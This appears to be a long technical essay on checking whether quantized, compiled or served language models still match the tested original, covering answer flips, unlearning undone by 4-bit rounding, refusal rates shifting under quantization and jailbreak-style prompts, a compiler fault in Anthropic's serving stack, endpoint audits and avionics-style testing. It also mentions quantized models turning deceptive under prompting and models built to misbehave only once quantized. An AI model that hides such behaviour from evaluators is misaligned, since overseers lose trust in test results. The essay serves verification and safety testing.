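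Gains keep up with losses, even though a question has several wrong answers and only one right one. This is because models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so rounding changes a larger share of them. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If one in three of those lands on the right option, the model gains about 18. The score falls by only 1.2 points, but 48 answers have flipped and 83 have changed in total. (Dutta and colleagues found that the chance of landing on the right option is usually better than one in three, which brings the gains even closer to the losses.)

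Flips matter less if the benchmark closely matches the job, because a model that sorts parcels equally well after quantization may be good enough even if it missorts different parcels. But language models do many jobs that no benchmark covers. Dutta and colleagues also tested models on written conversations and found that quantized copies with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, so the flips indicated a decline that the accuracy scores did not show.

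### Which answers change

An answer is more likely to flip when the original barely preferred it. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests a simple formula for this on reward models, which score other models' answers and help to train them. Let m be the original model's margin between two answers, and suppose that quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The answer flips if the noise cancels the margin and reverses it:

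P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of 2σ gives about 2%. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30, so its predictions were conservative. But to find σ, a tester has to compare scores from both models, so the formula can't replace running the quantized one.

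Confident answers can change too. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examines two models that choose between given options. For one, the original gave its first choice a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 86% of the answers that changed in an NVFP4 copy. But the copy also changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident. Rane's method of rerunning the least confident items takes little compute and can detect that a copy behaves differently, but it can't show that the other answers are unchanged.

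Some answers change even without quantization, because a restart can change the order in which numbers are added. *Exact on Paper* (2026) proposes a test that allows for this. A quantized copy passes if its accuracy is within one point of the original's and its flip rate is no more than half a point above the rate between repeated runs of the original, allowing for sampling error. Two 8-bit configurations passed on accuracy but failed on flip rate.

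One restarted run of the original also failed. The three restarted runs differed from one another on 0.74% to 1.83% of the items, depending on the pair, and the tester had compared the failing run with the two that happened to agree most closely. Someone who runs the original only once cannot tell how many flips quantization caused.

### Deleted knowledge that returns

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget private information or copyrighted text, a process called unlearning. They usually want to do this without making the model worse at everything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit quantization can undo the forgetting.

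"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" reports tests of unlearning methods on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization to 4 bits, they retained 83%.

The next table shows one of these methods on the novels. The score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100:

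| Version | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Model never trained on the novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.8 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| 8-bit | 99.0 | 12.4 | Not reported |
| 4-bit | 85.3 | 75.6 | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model does about as well as one that never saw the novels. At 4 bits, it recovers most of the text, scoring 75.6. Zhang and colleagues describe this as retaining about 89%, because they compare it with the 4-bit model's score of 85.3 before unlearning. It is 76% of the full-precision model's score of 99.8 before unlearning. The 83% average probably uses the 4-bit comparison too.

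The likely cause is rounding. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.47 to 0.43, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.2 gives 0.4 in both cases and erases the edit. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities are designed to make small edits, so the quantized model can end up close to a quantized version of the original.

Finer rounding preserves more of the edits. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the rounded values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If the weights are spread evenly between these values, an edit of 0.5 changes about 2% of the stored weights at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits. Weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step, so part of the edit remains, but only as a few large changes.

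A check of general quality would not have caught the problem, because the model in the table scored higher after quantization. Its score on related material it was supposed to remember rose from 33.7 to 51.3 after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing with GPTQ or AWQ did not prevent the recovery in tests on the news articles.

Larger edits survive quantization better but can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network. With a version of the same method, this reduced the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Newer methods have made the forgetting more durable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 0.87 for reproducing the novels at 4 bits, and *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

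Quantization therefore doesn't always undo unlearning, but a developer can't rule it out by testing the full-precision file. This applies even to developers who publish only full-precision weights, because other people will probably make 4-bit copies.

### Refusals

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a quantized copy that keeps its quality also keeps this behaviour. The study covered 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, including the unquantized baselines. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10:

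| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M (about 4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (about 3-bit) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (about 2-bit) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column uses verdicts from a language model acting as judge. The worst copy's refusal rate fell by 68 points on the measure Kadadekar used to identify hidden dangers.

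The study's measure of quality is weak because it only compares the wording of an answer with a reference text. The score rose by more than 8 points for that worst copy, a GPTQ version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Quantization is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so a better test of quality might have flagged this copy. Kadadekar worked alone and used no human judges, but a second language model agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers and confirmed every hidden danger.

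In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) fixed the main tests in advance, compared three small chat models with their quantized copies, and found that safety behaviour changed in both directions. On 400 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits.

This didn't make the 4-bit Llama safer in general, because it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B behaved much like its original on those prompts. But when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, the copy continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own labels for a sample of the replies gave a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of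 error.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise changed the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average change close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error tended to reverse the change in behaviour. With errors half as large as the real ones, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as before but already complied 5.8 points less often.

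AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M produced neither. The pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to matter, which would explain why studies of different quantized copies disagree. The results cover only three small models, but they give little reason to expect 4-bit copies to behave alike.

An overall refusal rate can also hide flips. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies quantization of the cache in which a model keeps intermediate results about the text so far. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B refused 33.4% of 320 harmful prompts, compared with 35.6% before quantization. The net loss was only seven refusals, but the model complied with 23 prompts it had previously refused and newly refused 16 others. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused more prompts overall but complied with about 25 it had previously refused.

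In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), quantized models gave fairly stable and accurate answers to neutral prompts and prompts that asked for honesty, but prompts that encouraged deception often made them abandon true answers.

All these changes were accidental, but researchers have also built models that pass tests at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

### Which file to test

The checkpoint's average score on ordinary English tasks is a reasonable estimate of the score for a well-made 8-bit copy. A short test of the copy is still worthwhile, because conversions can fail outright. Kaya left one GPTQ conversion out of the study because it was so badly damaged. A 4-bit copy needs the full benchmark, including tests in the languages and at the document lengths its users will work with.

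If the evidence concerns particular answers, such as those to a list of medical questions that the model must get right, the developer has to run those questions on the quantized copy, even at 8 bits. Repeated runs of the original checkpoint show how many answers would differ even without quantization.

Claims about refusals or deleted knowledge need a separate test for each low-bit file. A pass for a Q4_K_M file is not evidence about an AWQ file made from the same checkpoint, and a good score for quality can't replace the test. No 8-bit copy in Kaya's study showed a significant change in refusal rate after correction for the number of tests, so 8 bits is the safer choice where memory allows. But even at 8 bits, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of the prompts in one of the tests.

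Testing the quantized file alone may not be enough. A server can compress the cache without changing the model's weights, so a matching checksum doesn't show that the model will refuse the same requests it refused in testing. The developer has to test the file with the inference engine and cache settings that people will use, and record the engine and settings with the results.

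## Compiler faults in served models

A served model can give wrong answers even if its weights are the ones the developer tested, because the compiled program that runs them may contain a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such fault in unusual detail. It covers three bugs that made answers from the company's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was the compiler fault, which was in XLA, the compiler that produces machine code for Google's TPU chips.

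### How the most probable token disappeared

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program that serves the model discards the least likely tokens and picks one of the rest at random. Anthropic keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. To find them, the program has to sort the tokens, which is complicated because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more.

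In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token, even when it was supposed to always choose it. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The models computed probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so a compiler setting that is on by default allows XLA to carry out some operations in 32 bits to speed up the program.

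The extra precision caused a problem because only some of the operations had it. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. The next step keeps every token whose probability reaches that value, but it uses the rounded numbers. The most probable token is now at 0.4004, below the threshold, so the program discards it. Anthropic's code was more complicated, but its operations also ran at different precisions and produced different results for which token was the most probable.

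Anthropic concluded that XLA had behaved as the setting allows. The program did something its developers didn't want even though the compiler had no bug, as also happened when Microsoft's optimizer left a password in memory.

### The bug behind the workaround

On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that selects tokens. The rewrite fixed the precision mismatch, so the engineers removed the workaround. But the workaround had also hidden a compiler bug in the approximate top-k operation.

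An exact top-k operation finds the k highest values in a list. An approximate one is faster because it may miss some of them. One way to do this is to divide the list into groups and keep only the highest value in each. Suppose a program wants the two most probable of eight tokens:

| | Probabilities | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Group 2 | 0.15, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.15 |

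The program misses the token with probability 0.20, which is actually the second most probable. Such misses become rare with many more groups. The method should never miss the most probable token, because that token always has the highest value in its group.

For certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiled operation on Anthropic's TPUs returned completely wrong results. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

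The same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next. The fault depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k operation, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic does not explain why, but compilers often optimize neighbouring operations together, so the same operation can become different instructions in a different program. The batch size, which can change with the number of people using a server, presumably mattered too.

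The sample-program method from avionics could miss a fault like this, because approximate top-k could have worked perfectly in a small sample program. An engineer who turned on the debugging tools was also no longer testing quite the same program that served users.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change for all three models.

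### Why the evaluations missed it

Before a full release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the new version on a small part of its service. These checks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if the program drops the best token in the middle of a calculation, the model may correct the odd result.

The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Its score will typically differ from 800 by about 13 through chance alone, so nobody would notice a compiler fault that spoils three answers.

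Users complained, but the three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations where the model had made errors.

The engineers repaired the program by switching to exact top-k, which no longer slowed it down as much as it once had. They also moved some other operations to 32 bits and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Like the seL4 developers who rearranged code to avoid known compiler bugs, they stopped using the faulty operation. Meanwhile, they worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

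Anthropic has developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Unlike the tests under DO-178C, this testing has to be continuous because conditions on a busy server keep changing.

### How often compilers silently give wrong results

Researchers have found many bugs in deep-learning compilers by generating random networks, much as Csmith generates random C programs. *NNSmith* (2022) describes a tool that builds valid networks and then searches for inputs that do not produce infinities or undefined values, since those values could cause false alarms or hide real bugs. The tool found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNXRuntime and PyTorch, and developers confirmed or fixed 58 of them.

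Many compiler bugs cause a crash, which alerts the developer. The share that silently give wrong results depends on how researchers collect the bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 123 bugs in the part of PyTorch's compiler that turns a Python program into a graph. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 7 caused timeouts, and 28 (23%) made the compiled program behave differently from the original. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025), which describes another testing tool, reports 6 such inconsistencies among 42 confirmed bugs (14%).

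The share was much higher among the bugs that PyTorch's developers considered most urgent. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 57 of 138 high-priority reports about the compiler (41%) concerned wrong outputs. They contrast this with 26% in an earlier study of 575 bugs in deep-learning compilers. Urgent reports are not a typical sample, so 41% may overstate how common wrong outputs are. But people report crashes more readily because they are easier to notice, so the lower figures are probably underestimates.

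Li and colleagues describe a silent bug that stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. They also tried five existing testing tools on a set of known silent bugs, and together the tools detected only 33.8% of them. The tools found none of the bugs in which the compiler builds or reuses the wrong graph, because these often involve parts of a program that do no arithmetic and that the tools don't test.

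Some faults appear only after the compiler has processed other code. Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, describe two PyTorch functions with the same structure, one that adds its inputs and one that multiplies them. Given 6 and 3, the adding function correctly returned 9. The multiplying function would have passed a test on its own, but when it ran next on the same inputs, it returned 9 instead of 18 because the compiler reused the code it had saved for the adding function.

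In another case, a compiled model kept using its old weights after the user loaded new ones. A checksum or an aviation part number would confirm that the new file was correct, even though the program was not using it.

Ge and colleagues built a tool that runs a series of calls three ways: without compilation, with compilation but no saved code, and with the saved code from earlier calls. It found 117 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore. In 35 of them, the result was wrong only because of earlier calls. By the time of the paper, the researchers had reported 39 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 35 of those.

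All these bugs were accidental, but researchers have also shown that compilation is open to deliberate abuse.

### Comparing two samples of text

People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't inspect the compiler or the weights. If the developer has published the weights, users can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the server's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

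The tester sends the same prompts to the reference copy and the server and collects several answers per prompt from each. Both choose tokens at random, so even two perfect copies would give different answers. The tester therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

To measure similarity, the test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. (The rule for measuring similarity is called a kernel, and this one is based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ.) Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and each source gives two answers:

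- **Reference:** "very blue today" and "very blue now"
- **Server:** "quite grey today" and "quite grey now"

The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two server answers. Comparing each reference answer with each server answer gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5. The estimated distance between the sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

distance = similarity within reference + similarity within server − 2 × similarity between them

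= 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

A permutation test can show whether 3 is surprisingly large. The tester mixes the four answers, divides them into two pairs and recalculates the distance. The three ways to form the pairs give distances of 3, 0 and −3. (The estimate can be negative even though a true distance can't.) If the two sources were identical, each division would be equally likely, so the real one would give the largest distance a third of the time by chance. Four answers are therefore far too few. With hundreds of answers, the tester can shuffle them many times and see how rarely a random division gives a distance as large as the real one.

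Gao and colleagues evaluated the test on models they had altered in ways such as quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. They used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, and allowed a 5% false alarm rate. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

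They then audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity. Because a company might reasonably run a model at either 16 or 32 bits, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

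These endpoints date from the summer of 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the same companies today. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, although he did the work at Stanford and did not share the results with the company before publication. The test can't show whether a flagged endpoint had a compiler bug, used quantized weights or differed for some other reason.

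Later researchers have used the method on unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports tests of three such services. One provider's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. The tests used the official service as the reference because OpenAI has not published the models' weights. A user can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, which might reveal a fault introduced by an update.

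### Checking individual tokens

A tester could learn more from each answer if they could reproduce it exactly, but this is rarely possible on a server. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is processing. In models that send each token to only some parts of the network, other people's requests can also affect which parts process it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove most of this variation on one type of hardware, but companies use many types.

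The Token-DiFR method allows for small numerical differences but removes the deliberate randomness. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A tester who knows the seed, the starting value for the random numbers, can generate the same ones.

Suppose the reference model gives "know" a score of 5.0 and "have" 4.9, and the random numbers added to them are 0.2 and 0.6. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the server should choose "have". If it chose "know", the gap between the totals is 0.3. Rounding alone usually causes no gap or a tiny one, while a quantized model causes larger gaps more often. As in the earlier word-by-word comparison, both models work from the same text, which here is the server's own answer.

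More than 98% of tokens normally match, so the tester averages the gaps over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The researchers also simulated a token-selection bug in which the program picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or the top 32 tokens, regardless of the model's scores. The method detected both versions of the bug in Llama 3.1 8B. For a larger Qwen model, it missed the top-2 version when the researchers treated several types of GPU as acceptable, because ordinary differences between GPUs hid the fault. It detected this version when they used the same hardware and software for the reference and the server, or when they gave more weight to rare, large gaps.

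A reference that matches the served model's hardware and software can share its faults. If Anthropic had compared its TPU servers with a reference that used the same compiler and chips, both might have produced the same error. Ordinary processors ran the top-k code correctly, so a reference on one of those could have revealed the fault. A developer probably needs a matched reference to find small changes in the model and a second reference, with a different compiler and chip, to find faults that matched systems share.

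A second method compares compressed copies of the network's activations and can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. It requires the server to record extra data. It also does not check how the server selects tokens, so it would probably have missed Anthropic's compiler bug.

Cryptographic proofs can give much stronger guarantees than either method, but they are still far too slow for a busy service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

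Systems that combine a model with other tools need more than one tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes rerunning a disputed step several times and accepting the original output if its median difference from the new ones is small enough. A step with a fixed seed can be checked against a narrow numerical tolerance, but freely generated text has to be compared by meaning. A live web search might return something different the second time, so the system records the result and reuses it. Rerunning the later steps can then show that they follow from the recorded result, but not that the search returned it.

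### Checks by the developer

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, publishes tools for checking other companies' servers. The first focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to other programs. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of prompts to a server and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies reached only 61 to 72% similarity on this kind of comparison.

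Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks. Moonshot released them with the K2.6 model after finding widespread differences between its own service and others. One check uses competition mathematics because the long answers can expose cache bugs and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. Other checks cover images, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives companies early access to new models so they can find problems before release, and plans to publish their results.

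These checks are easier to interpret than a statistical distance, because a failed tool call shows what went wrong. But they treat Moonshot's own service as correct. Anthropic's compiler bug affected its own service but not the other platforms offering Claude, so the developer's version isn't always the best reference.

### What a difference says about safety

A detected difference means that test results for the reference model may not apply to the served one, but not that the served model is less safe. A watermark could change the wording of every answer without affecting which requests the model fulfills, while a model only a small distance from the reference could still give a few dangerous answers. Even for programming ability, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between distance and accuracy, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

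Passing the test is also weak evidence that a company serves the right model. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as proof, because the test covers only the sampled answers. If all the prompts came from Wikipedia, as in one part of the 2024 audit, a pass would provide almost no evidence about refusals. A fault that depends on the batch size could also be absent during sampling and return an hour later.

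A tester who cares about refusals can record only whether each answer to a harmful request is a refusal, instead of comparing tokens. Watermarks and harmless changes of wording would then no longer cause alarms. Because the test compares answers to the same prompt, new refusals on some prompts would not cancel out lost refusals on others, as they can in an overall refusal rate. The tester would still have to read the changed answers to see whether the served model had become more dangerous or merely more cautious.

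## Coverage, traceability and sample size

Object-code verification suits avionics software because four things are usually true of it. The software has written requirements, and coverage shows engineers what they haven't tested. They can also find whatever the compiler added and read it, and any faults are accidents. Neural networks meet these conditions only in part, and a helicopter's load estimator comes much closer than a chatbot:

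| | Level A avionics program | Helicopter load estimator | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers compare the output with | Written requirements | Known loads, with limits on the error | Benchmark answers, rules about refusals, the reference checkpoint |
| What full code coverage shows | The tests reached every branch | Very little | Very little |
| What the transformation changes | It adds instructions that engineers can identify | Every weight, if the team quantizes | Every weight, if the developer quantizes |
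| Who could cause a failure on purpose | Someone who tampers with the code or tools | Someone who tampers with the code, tools or training data | The same people, and anyone who can type a prompt |

### Requirements for a network

Engineers can test a load estimator against its designer's limits on the error. Unlike the requirement for a fuel pump, which specifies the right response to every pressure, a limit on the average error doesn't specify the answer for any one flight. Whether the estimator passes depends on which flights are in the test set, so the choice of flights is effectively part of the requirement.

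*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes training the network before software development begins and then treating it as the low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so it is detailed enough to program from. The conversion then has a clear target, because the program has to compute what the trained network computes.

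DO-178C also requires teams to verify low-level requirements and trace them to higher-level ones, but nobody can do this for individual weights. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to Level D, where those objectives don't apply. Collins's altitude adviser is also Level D.

Comparing a 4-bit copy of a language model with the reference checkpoint can show whether an answer changed, but not whether either answer is right. Benchmarks include correct answers to only a small part of what people ask. A rule such as "refuse dangerous requests" is much harder to test than a pressure limit, because reasonable people disagree about which chemistry questions are dangerous.

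A developer can make the problem easier by giving the model a narrower task. If a model only sorts customer emails into 12 departments, the developer can write requirements such as "send at least 99% of fraud reports to the fraud team" and test the deployed copy against them. Narrowing the task doesn't help a company that sells a general assistant.

### One test that executes everything

Consider a network that calculates how far apart two sensor readings are. Its first hidden neuron computes x1 − x2, its second computes x2 − x1, and each replaces a negative total with zero. The output neuron adds the two results. The same few lines of code can run all three neurons:

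```
for each neuron j:
    total = 0
    for each input i:
        total = total + weight[j][i] * x[i]
    if total < 0 then total = 0
    output[j] = total
```

With readings of 3 and 1, the hidden neurons' totals are 2 and −2, and the network correctly returns 2. This single test executes every line and evaluates the `if` condition as both true and false. It even achieves MC/DC, the coverage DO-178C requires at Level A, because each decision has only one condition.

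Suppose a converter stores the second neuron's weight for x2 as 0 instead of 1. The test still passes because that neuron's total is now −3, which also becomes zero. But with readings of 1 and 3, the network returns 0 instead of 2.

Structural coverage is also a weak measure of testing for larger networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but coverage only records which instructions used them.

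Code coverage is still useful for the software around the network. An inference engine may choose different routines for different batch sizes, and a coverage tool can show if the tests never ran one of them. This could help find a fault like Anthropic's, which appeared only at certain batch sizes, although running the faulty routine once might not have exposed it.

### Counting neurons instead of instructions

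Researchers have tried to measure coverage of the network itself. The simplest measure is neuron coverage, which dates from 2017. It is the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates. In the example above, the first test leaves the second hidden neuron inactive. A tester who noticed this might also test the readings 1 and 3 and find the fault.

But suppose the converter had stored that neuron's weights as −4 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. Both tests would then pass, and neuron coverage would be complete. With readings of 0 and 3, the network would return 6 instead of 3.

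*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several finer measures. One divides the range of values each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another checks for values outside that range, and a third records which neurons have been among the most active in their layer. Sign-sign coverage, one form of MC/DC adapted for networks, requires tests to show that a change in one neuron's sign can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that this criterion is stricter than neuron coverage.

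The evidence against neuron coverage, the simplest measure, is strong. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% neuron coverage, which leaves a tester little reason to continue. In the paper's own work, unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage was complete.

Finer coverage measures take longer to satisfy, but they share the questionable assumption that a test of one input is some evidence about others in the same region of the input space. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary code, where two inputs that follow the same path run the same instructions. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that it fails for networks because adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, occur throughout the regions these measures define. A passing test therefore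 doesn't show that nearby inputs are safe.

Newer measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine Neural Coverage, a leading measure published in 2023. They find that adding tests can lower its score and that the order of the tests can change it, both of which violate basic rules for coverage. They also question how the original study ranked the test suites it used as evidence. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search for a good measure to language models.

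A more promising approach is to measure how well the tests cover the operating conditions. Durand and colleagues describe landing conditions by features such as the distance to the runway, the angle of approach, the time of day and the location. A team can then see that it has no test at dusk from 3 nautical miles and create one. Ten features with five values each give almost 10 million combinations. A team can't test them all, but each missing combination is at least a situation that a pilot would recognize.

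### A change in every weight

A bounds check adds a comparison and a jump in one place, where an engineer can confirm that the limit is right, while a quantizer changes every weight a little. Each of these changes is easy to trace, because every stored weight corresponds to exactly one original weight. For example, a weight of 0.43 might be stored as 0.4. In this narrow sense, a quantized network is more traceable than compiled code.

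But the changes act together. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.1. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the total typically moves by about 1.8. If every weight moves by 0.1 in the same direction, the total moves by 100. An engineer inspecting the weights one at a time would approve them all in both cases. Kaya's experiments with chat models also suggest that the pattern of the errors matters.

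A team can measure the combined effect of the changes instead of inspecting them. It runs both versions of the network on the same inputs and checks whether the outputs differ by more than an error margin, as the helicopter team did. If they do, the team can return one layer at a time to full precision and see which one brings the outputs back within the margin. This may locate the problem, but sometimes no single layer is responsible.

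### Weights as a data file

Dmitriev and colleagues advise against treating a weights file as a parameter data item, although it seems to fit DO-178C's definition of one. A parameter data item can be verified separately only if all the behaviour that results from it can be verified. They consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks that people can't interpret. The helicopter team nevertheless uses the parameter data item category for its weight estimator.

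The two positions are closer than they look, because the helicopter team still has to repeat its accuracy tests whenever it retrains the network.

Even for this small estimator, tests can't verify all the behaviour that results from the weights, because each input has 320 numbers. Under a strict reading of DO-178C, the team would therefore have to verify the weights and the program together.

### What failure-free tests can establish

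Without useful coverage or readable code, the evidence for a network depends heavily on how many tests it passes. If each test independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 random tests pass can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, if n tests all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

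Random testing can provide enough evidence for some safety systems. Sizewell B's primary protection system was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. If the 55,000 random tests in its assessment all passed and resembled real demands, they would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about one in 18,000. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

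Durand and colleagues allow their runway detector to fail once in 10,000 approaches, which would take about 30,000 failure-free approaches to demonstrate. Their company's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so it could collect that many approaches in about a year and a half if each flight provided a usable one. But they kept only 3,488 real images for certification, from nine flights, and images from the same flight are too similar to count as independent tests. They therefore estimate the failure rate from simulated approaches, so the estimate also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

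Testing can't confirm failure rates as low as those people associate with the most critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

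Faster testing helps if the system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten a second, like a flight-control computer, needs 1.14 million years. They add that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

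Computing is far cheaper now, and getting enough suitable test data has become the harder problem. A network that processes 1,000 images a second can get through 3 billion in 35 days. If it makes no errors, that is enough to limit its failure rate to about one in a billion per image. Limiting it to one failure in a billion hours, at ten images a second, would take more than 100 trillion images. 10,000 machines could process them in about four months, but nobody has that many independent, correctly labelled pictures of runways.

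Comparing a converted model with its reference checkpoint requires no labels, so a team can test the conversion on far more images than it could use to test accuracy. The images still have to resemble those the model will receive in service, and the comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

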